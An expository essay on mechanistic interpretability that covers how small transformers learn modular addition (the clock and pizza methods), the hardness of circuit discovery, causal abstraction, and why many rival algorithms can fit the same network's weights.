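If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts three hours, it ends at 1. This is addition modulo 12, in which the count restarts every 12 hours. For any other modulus p, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113. The numbers reach the network as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. The researchers used 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums for training. The network soon got all the training sums right but failed on the rest. It got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking".

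By studying the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by rotation. Its first matrix turns a into two coordinates,

cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113

and does the same for b. The whole number k sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle between 0 and 113. The middle of the network then combines the coordinates according to two rules from school trigonometry:

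cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the last matrices give each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer. But with only one circle, some wrong answers score almost as high. When k is 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 is 112/113 of a full turn from the right one, so it scores 0.998. The network avoids these near ties by adding up the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

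The researchers tested this account by intervening on the network, and few accounts of how a trained network works are as well supported. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made it perform much worse, while removing everything else reduced its error by 70%. Of the 512 neurons in its middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency, and replacing those neurons with the formula didn't change the network's accuracy.

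Nanda and colleagues also tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the rotation method started to form after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before the network's answers to new sums improved.

In this case, researchers with complete access to the weights did find the algorithm, but it took a lot of manual work on a task that mathematicians have understood for centuries. The pattern became clear only after the researchers applied a Fourier transform to the weights.

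*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the structure researchers find in a network's weights can depend on the mathematical tool they use. Small networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but their weights appeared to mix all the frequencies together, as if they used a different and less readable method. The paper finds that this appearance came from using a Fourier transform suited to addition. With one suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out.

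These networks turn multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does with logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Since 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁷, which is the same as 3¹, or 3. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 6 × 4 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The network only has to add the exponents, which it can do on a circle. Researchers could read every weight in such networks before anyone noticed that they worked this way.

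### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that they don't all add by rotation. They call the rotation method, which Nanda and colleagues discovered, the "clock" and the new method the "pizza".

Both methods place the numbers on circles. The clock method has to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b, which attention makes possible. Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention in one of their networks so that it couldn't respond to the input. That network used the pizza method, which takes the point halfway between a and b.

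A clock face shows why the midpoint is useful. The pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add to 1 modulo 12, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre, from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Pairs that add to 2 have their midpoints on the line from 1 to 7. Each sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, and the areas around the lines look like slices of pizza.

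In coordinates, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in the large brackets gives the direction of the line, at half the angle the network needs. Doubling the angle takes little more than absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Both are 1 at 0°, 0 at 45° and −1 at 90°, for instance. Networks can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is how the pair-comparison network measured its gaps. The two methods therefore give a candidate answer c different scores:

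- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness of the pizza method. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. The extra factor is 0 for both pairs, so every candidate gets the same score. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, because 59 is odd, but those that are nearly opposite still get weak scores. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. With only one circle it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. The clock network got all of them right with three.

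Zhong and colleagues used two main measurements to tell the methods apart:

| Measurement | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry: how similarly the score responds to small changes in the position of a and the position of b | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance: how much the right answer's score varies among pairs that are equally far apart, compared with all pairs | 0.85 | 0.17 |

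The pizza method uses only the average of the two positions, so moving either number by the same small amount has the same effect. In the clock method, the effect of moving a depends on where b is. The second measurement detects the pizza formula's extra factor, which depends on the distance between a and b. The researchers also kept one circle at a time in the pizza network and found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

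Whether a network used the clock or the pizza depended on its design. As the researchers increased attention strength from none to full, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza to the clock, and wider networks switched at higher attention strengths. Many networks fitted neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clear circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for later.

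The clock and pizza networks are a good reason to keep Zednik's what-question and how-question separate. They give the same answers to all 3,481 possible sums, so a complete table of those answers couldn't show which method either network uses. Rumelhart and McClelland made the same point about two ways of sorting a list, but people wrote those programs, whereas training produced both networks' methods.

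However, this point depends on what we count as the output. Each network produces 59 scores, and its answer is the number with the highest score. The two networks compute the same function if the output is the answer, but different functions if it is the full list of scores. In the second case, distance irrelevance can distinguish them without examining their internals, because it uses only the scores. A question about what a network computes therefore has no definite answer until we specify the output.

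### One abstract algorithm

Rotations also appear in a different type of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures relies on periodic features and the same trigonometric rules.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

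The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Take a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. This works because 7 and 13 have no common divisor greater than 1 and the range contains 7 × 13 = 91 numbers. Mathematicians call each of these evenly spaced lists a coset.

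A prime such as 59 or 113 has no factors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. On the circle with k = 14 in the network that adds modulo 113, the numbers closest to the right answer are those 8 above and 8 below it, and the next closest are those 16 away. A neuron that uses this circle responds to a group of neighbouring numbers. Other circles group the numbers differently, and only the right answer is near the middle of the right group on every circle.

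The algorithm therefore has three steps:

1. Choose a few frequencies.
2. For each frequency, use neurons that respond to the approximate cosets that contain a + b.
3. Add up the support for each candidate and choose the highest.

McCracken and colleagues proved that if the neurons respond in sine waves, the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to score clearly highest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found that the number in trained networks grew in the same way. They tested transformers of the clock and pizza types, as well as simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers. When they replaced every neuron in the simpler networks with fitted sine waves, the networks still got every test sum right. They also trained networks to add modulo 66, which is not prime, and these tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets.

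The theory fits the later layers of transformers less neatly, because describing the neurons there takes a more complicated formula. McCracken and colleagues also don't know why adding a second hidden layer to a simple network reduces the number of frequencies from about half the modulus to a handful.

This is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' findings, because the clock and the pizza are ways to compute a score from two points on a circle, while the approximate theorem describes how the scores from several circles determine the answer. McCracken and colleagues compare the theorem to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail we include in the description. A less detailed description fits more networks but explains less about each one.

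In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues call the approximate theorem a computational-level solution in Marr's sense. They also explain that Marr's algorithmic level concerns how a problem is solved, which better describes what they found. The computation is addition modulo n, which can be done in other ways. A person would add the numbers and subtract n if the total is n or more, and a table of all the answers would also work.

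The computational label would also make McCracken and colleagues' discovery trivial. Networks that get every sum right perform the same computation by definition, so showing this takes no experiments. Their shared procedure is interesting because they could have used different ones. McCracken and colleagues seem to use "computational" to mean "more abstract than a circuit", but as McClamrock argued, a system can have several algorithmic layers. The approximate theorem is one such layer, with the clock or the pizza below it. McCracken and colleagues use Marr's levels only to look back on earlier disagreements, so their results don't depend on the label.

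### The cost of searching for circuits

The researchers who explained modular addition knew the task and recognised the mathematics. Researchers studying a language model often know neither the task nor the mathematics, so many start with an automated search for the neurons responsible for a behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard such searches are in networks made of simple layers of neurons, which transformers also contain.

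One version of the problem is to find a small set of neurons that, on its own, gives the same output as the whole network for a given input. Trying every set would take too long, because even the 512 neurons in the middle layer of the network that adds modulo 113 form 2⁵¹² sets, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved it quickly in every case could also be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly, including the travelling salesman problem. Nobody has found a fast method for any of these problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

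The problem remains hard even in networks with few layers, and no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Finding a set of neurons to disable or overwrite to change the output is also hard. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, had already argued that understanding circuits would remain intrinsically hard even if researchers overcame many other obstacles, and that approximation would not help.

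Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is even harder. Adolfi and colleagues think this difficulty partly explains why some circuits match a model on test data but fail on other inputs.

Some easier searches are still useful. Researchers can quickly find a circuit that reproduces the output for one input, along with at least one neuron that the circuit can't do without. They can switch off neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons that were still on just before the change form the circuit, and the last one switched off is essential to it. But the circuit may contain many neurons it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues say that a popular automated method, which goes through components one by one and removes those that make little difference, is well suited to finding circuits of this kind.

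Researchers can also easily find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another by running the inputs and comparing the activations. These neurons closely resemble the grandmother cell, and Marr's complaint about it applies to them too.

These are worst-case results, so trained networks may have a structure that makes them easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, partly because different search methods often disagree. But their proofs don't rule out successes like the modular addition result. Nanda and colleagues noticed a pattern, formed a hypothesis and tested it, rather than searching through sets of neurons for the smallest circuit. Testing a proposed circuit on a given input is much easier than finding one. Even the smallest circuit would still need an explanation of its steps, and Vilas and colleagues found that many studies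 lack one.

Research on language models has so far produced only partial explanations. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka conclude in their survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) that most work addresses only parts of the goal of reverse-engineering a network, such as locating a feature, finding a circuit or separating the different roles of one neuron. For example, OpenAI's circuit for quotation marks explains one small skill in its sparse models. Liu and colleagues' 2026 study of word frequency covers models with up to 70 billion parameters, but it analyses only the last matrix and does not explain how the earlier layers determine which tokens the context supports.

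## Can different algorithms be read into the same weights?

Anyone who asks Zednik's how-question assumes that the network implements an algorithm. Small networks that add by the clock or the pizza method do seem to implement one. But a researcher who proposes a particular algorithm still has to rule out others that would produce the same outputs.

The short description of the pair-comparison network, for instance, starts by comparing x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄. When the inputs are zeros and ones, a rival description could instead start by comparing x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄. Both procedures answer "same" exactly when the number of ones is even, so the network's answers to all sixteen inputs fit both.

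### Matching interventions

Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to define what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. The algorithm has to predict what the network does when somebody interferes with it, as well as when it runs normally. There are two ways to get from an intervention on the network to a result in the algorithm's terms. One is to intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result upward. The other is to translate the intervention first, make it in the algorithm, and run the algorithm. The two must always agree:

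τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

L is the detailed model, here the network, and H is the simpler one, the algorithm. Run computes the values of all of a model's variables after an intervention. τ maps states of the network to states of the algorithm, and ω maps interventions on the network, such as i, to interventions on the algorithm.

For the pair-comparison network, τ maps the first two hidden neurons to "the first pair matches" if their values are equal, and does the same with the next two for the second pair. It maps the output to "same" or "different", as before.

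For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first hidden layer holds (1, 0, 0, 0) and the answer is "different". For (1, 1, 0, 1), where the first pair is equal, the first two hidden values are both 0. Substituting these into the first case changes the layer to (0, 0, 0, 0), so the output drops from 0.01 to 0 and the answer becomes "same". In the short description, the matching intervention changes "the first pair matches" from false to true. The second pair also matches, so the answer should indeed be "same".

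Making the same replacement for (1, 0, 0, 1) should change the answer from "same" to "different", because the first pair now counts as matching and the second doesn't. The layer changes to (0, 0, 0, 1) and the output rises from 0 to 0.01, as predicted. The rest of the network uses only the gaps within the two pairs, and the replacement gives the first gap the value it has for the other input, so the prediction holds for all 256 ways of choosing one input to run and another to copy from.

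The rival procedure fails this test. The four neurons in the first hidden layer are all zero for both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so swapping their values between these runs changes nothing. But x₁ equals x₃ only in the first input, so if the network followed the rival procedure, swapping the result of that comparison should change the answer. The layer no longer shows whether x₁ equals x₃, which the rival procedure uses.

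*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions isn't enough to locate each of the algorithm's variables in the network. Constructive abstraction, a stricter version, assigns each variable its own group of neurons, as in this example.

### Why trained networks need a rotation

The pair-comparison network has hand-written weights that give each comparison its own neurons, but training rarely produces such a clear separation. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier experiments with a network trained on the same puzzle. The experimenters couldn't find a separate group of neurons for each comparison, but they found the comparisons after rotating the activations of a hidden layer, which means describing the same activations with a different set of axes.

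Suppose that a layer stores two quantities, a and b, and that training has spread them over two neurons:

n₁ = 0.6a − 0.8b

n₂ = 0.8a + 0.6b

If a and b are both 1, the neurons hold −0.2 and 1.4. An experimenter who wants to change a to 0 might copy n₁ from a run where a and b are both 0. The neurons then hold 0 and 1.4, which corresponds to a = 1.12 and b = 0.84, so the swap has changed both quantities without setting a to 0.

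The solution is to calculate a = 0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂ and b = −0.8n₁ + 0.6n₂, set a to 0, leave b at 1, and convert back, which gives −0.8 and 0.6. The network's next matrix can do the same calculation, so storing the quantities in this mixed form requires no extra computation.

In a layer with hundreds of neurons, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so a method called distributed alignment search learns it. The researchers choose an algorithm, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation until swaps along the new axes have the effects that the algorithm predicts. They then test the rotation on held-out examples. The share of swaps with the predicted effect is called interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short.

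The search is for a translation that makes the chosen algorithm fit, so a high score is stronger evidence for that algorithm if other algorithms would have scored badly.

### More than 45,000 explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards single out one explanation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways, such as "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough that its circuits could be searched exhaustively.

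Méloux and colleagues searched in two ways. One way started with finding circuits. They deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and kept each remainder that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that each remaining neuron could be read as. A neuron can often be read as more than one gate. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if every activation above 0.5 counts as "true", and an AND gate if only those above 1.5 do. They kept a reading only if it was consistent with the gates before and after it.

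This search found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. The other method started from an algorithm and looked for neurons where swaps had the predicted effects. The test on this network covered only two algorithms. Both achieved perfect swap accuracy, and they fitted the network in a total of 159 different ways.

The number of circuits probably overstates the disagreement, because a perfect circuit with an extra connection that has no effect counts as another perfect circuit. But the count doesn't treat swapping the labels "true" and "false" as a new interpretation, and it excludes gates spread over several neurons, which would have added more. The result for the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, since both passed the test that ruled out the rival description of the pair-comparison network.

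Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This gives some reason to hope that models using the same neurons for many tasks have fewer competing explanations. However, when Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run such a count on a large language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in models that large, but think somebody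 would have to show why.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even when the network and the algorithm are both fixed, more than one mapping between them may work.

### Any algorithm in almost any network

A rotation is a very limited kind of translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit, when a translation can rearrange a layer's activations in any way that someone could reverse. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

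- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

The theorem's interventions are swaps of the kind described above, which use values that actual inputs produce. The second condition means, roughly, that you can always tell from the activations which input the network received, so a flexible enough translation can look up the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input. The third condition means that some change to the activations will always make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

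The pair-comparison network doesn't meet the second condition, because its first hidden layer outputs the same four zeros for four different inputs. That is why the rival procedure could be ruled out. Language models probably meet the condition. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer almost certainly meets it before training, if its numbers have unlimited precision.

They then tried to learn such translations in practice, using small reversible neural networks. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm they tested uses one inner variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name.

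They applied this to Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The swap accuracy was 100% even for untrained models with random weights. The two smallest models couldn't do the task even after full training, but the algorithm could still be fitted to them, though less accurately than before training. For the puzzle about two pairs, the most flexible translation reached more than 80% on an untrained network.

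These results go beyond the theorem, since an untrained model doesn't meet the fifth condition. They are also the clearest sign that something is wrong with the test. A model with random weights has no procedure for working out who received a mango, so the procedure must have come from the translation.

Fitting an arbitrary algorithm wasn't always easy. One candidate algorithm for the puzzle copies the first object and then does everything else in a single step. Its swap accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance, whatever type of translation Sutter and colleagues used. Their further experiments suggest that the reversible networks were too small to learn the translation. Geiger and colleagues take this as a sign that such translations are very complex and contrived.

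### The wall that runs a word processor

Philosophers encountered this problem earlier, when debating whether minds are computer programs. John Searle wrote that the wall behind him implemented WordStar, a word processor of the time. Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves from one state to another by fixed rules. Such claims seem to imply that a rock has a mind, if having a mind only requires implementing the right program.

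In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) goes through Putnam's proof. The example is a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so its conditions in the seven successive minutes can be labelled s₁ to s₇. If A is defined as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton does.

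Chalmers objects that this matches only what happened in those seven minutes. A real implementation also has to go through the right states in circumstances that didn't arise, such as something jolting the rock or the automaton starting in another state. Causal abstraction includes this requirement, because interventions test what would have happened in other circumstances.

But Chalmers found that the requirement isn't strong enough by itself. If an object has a record of all its past inputs and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, it implements every automaton that has the same inputs and outputs, including what each would do in other circumstances. For example, one machine might always output 0, while another checks whether its input is a prime number and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine had a record and a dial, it would also implement the second by this definition.

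The record serves the same purpose as the second condition in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. In both cases, the system's state preserves the whole input, and the person defining the states uses that input to work out what the algorithm would be doing.

Chalmers's solution was to require the automaton's states to have parts, each corresponding to a separate region of the physical system. Very few objects have the right arrangement of interacting regions for a complicated program. Constructive abstraction is close to this idea, with groups of neurons as the regions. But trained networks spread their variables over shared neurons, so researchers have to allow a translation before they look for the parts. If they allow every translation, they lose the restriction that separate regions provided.

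Shagrir (2012) argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that one system could still implement several different automata at once, even under theories of implementation strict enough to rule out Putnam's claim that a rock implements every finite automaton. Méloux and colleagues' XOR network seems to be an example.

### Restricting the translations

The obvious response is to go back to rotations, or at least to linear translations, which only multiply the activations by a matrix. Untrained models no longer pass under these restrictions. In the sentence task, the linear translation's score roughly followed the 410-million-parameter model's own improvement, and came close to perfect only once the model had finished training. There is also reason to expect models to store information linearly, since each layer begins by multiplying its inputs by a matrix and can easily read out information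 stored that way.

But networks can also store variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, so no linear translation can separate two symbols that share a direction. A researcher who allows only linear translations will miss such variables, but allowing any translation will turn up variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They point out that a similar argument about how powerful a probe should be was never settled.

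Sutter, Yao and colleagues show in *Parasite Features* (November 2026) that linear translations can also mislead. They begin with a rule that no competent model of English follows: use "is" after "the man next to the counter" and "are" after "the woman next to the counter". They imagine adding one neuron to a model, with an activation of −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

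Suppose, using invented numbers, that the verb direction has the value −0.5 for both sentences, and that the model writes "are" when this value is above 0. The man's sentence is then the point (−1, −0.5) and the woman's is (1, −0.5). If we rotate the axes by 45° and replace the man's value along the new diagonal axis with the woman's, both coordinates of his point increase by 1. The result is (0, 0.5), so the model writes "are". The opposite swap gives (0, −1.5), so the model writes "is". Both results match the false rule's predictions, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

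Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They proved that a linear translation can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output, and that a rotation can do so under stricter conditions. They also produced the false gender rule in Pythia without adding a neuron.

That rule is implausible because the model writes "is" for both sentences without intervention. The other example is more worrying because it uses a step that other researchers had proposed as a plausible part of how a language model adds. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens. If a model does this too, replacing its "carry" variable with the value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change its answer from 91 to 81.

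In Llama 3.1 8B, a rotation alone couldn't produce this effect reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear translation could. In the two dimensions that translation used, Sutter and colleagues found one direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction that raised or lowered the answer by 10. For a genuine variable, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, the direction that separates the values and the direction that changes the output can align.

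They then deleted both dimensions from the model's activations. Its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it hardly needed them. This test isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, and the model might also carry ones nonlinearly. But it is still useful, and Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition passes it.

The same mistake could matter outside arithmetic. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether Zednik's loan system penalises applicants born abroad. The network may have one direction that separates these applicants from others, and an unrelated direction that raises RISK. A search could combine the two and appear to show discrimination that doesn't occur.

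### New inputs and simpler algorithms

A translation that works like a lookup table should fail on inputs that aren't in the table. In the sentence task, Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible translation on names that weren't in the translation's own training data, and the swap accuracy was low. This suggests that the translation had learned facts about particular names rather than a general variable for who gives something to whom.

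However, the new inputs have to be different enough. The same kind of translation had scored perfectly on new sentences with familiar names, even for untrained models, and parasite features also worked on held-out examples.

Geiger and colleagues think this kind of test matters because we rarely want to explain only the answers we have already seen. If we say that a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by comparing the comparisons, we also expect her to manage pairs of arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite a study of language models that had to say whether a price lay between two numbers. Finding the relevant variables with linear translations helped predict how the models would do on variants, such as prices in Turkish lira.

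Researchers can also look for inputs on which rival algorithms would fail in different ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* recommends studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown for this purpose. The pizza method's weak scores for some pairs of numbers are one such pattern.

Simplicity is a natural way to choose between two algorithms that pass all the available tests. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm is more likely to be the one the network learned, because training seems to favour compact solutions and the principles that let people describe a task briefly may be the ones a network needs to handle new cases. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for a completely different one just because it uses one more neuron.

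It is also unclear whether the algorithm or the translation should be simple. The algorithm fitted to the untrained Pythia models was very simple, and all the complexity was in the translation. A fair comparison would count both, but there is no agreed way to weigh a simpler algorithm against a more complicated translation.

### Accepting more than one

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm that passes their test, even under a contrived translation. Anyone with the translation can control the network in the algorithm's terms, and Geiger and colleagues think a minimal definition of implementation should require nothing more. They add that a true claim of this kind may explain very little.

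Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that solves the puzzle about two pairs. One part works out whether the first pair matches, and another works out the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. No part represents whether the second pair matches, but we can deduce it from the other two. If the first pair matches, the second does too exactly when the answer is "same". If the first pair doesn't match, the second does exactly when the answer is "different". A flexible translation can therefore find all three comparisons in the circuit. To intervene on the first comparison, though, we would have to overwrite one part and rewire another. Geiger and colleagues understand why people would hesitate to say that this circuit solves the puzzle by comparing each pair.

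Méloux and colleagues also consider whether researchers could do without a unique explanation, at least if the aim is only to predict or control a network. Physics has a precedent in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

Méloux and colleagues held the aim and the type of simplification fixed, and still found conflicting explanations of the XOR network, which differed on the steps it takes or the neurons that carry them out. The usual defence of having several explanations, that they serve different aims or differ in detail, therefore doesn't apply to this network. Someone who wants to switch a behaviour off can use whichever explanation works, but predicting what the network will do after more training, or with unfamiliar inputs, requires choosing between the explanations because they may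 lead to different predictions.

Geiger and colleagues think that choosing the right limits on translations requires knowing how the system learns, which their definition of implementation leaves out. They expect these limits to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between kinds of task.
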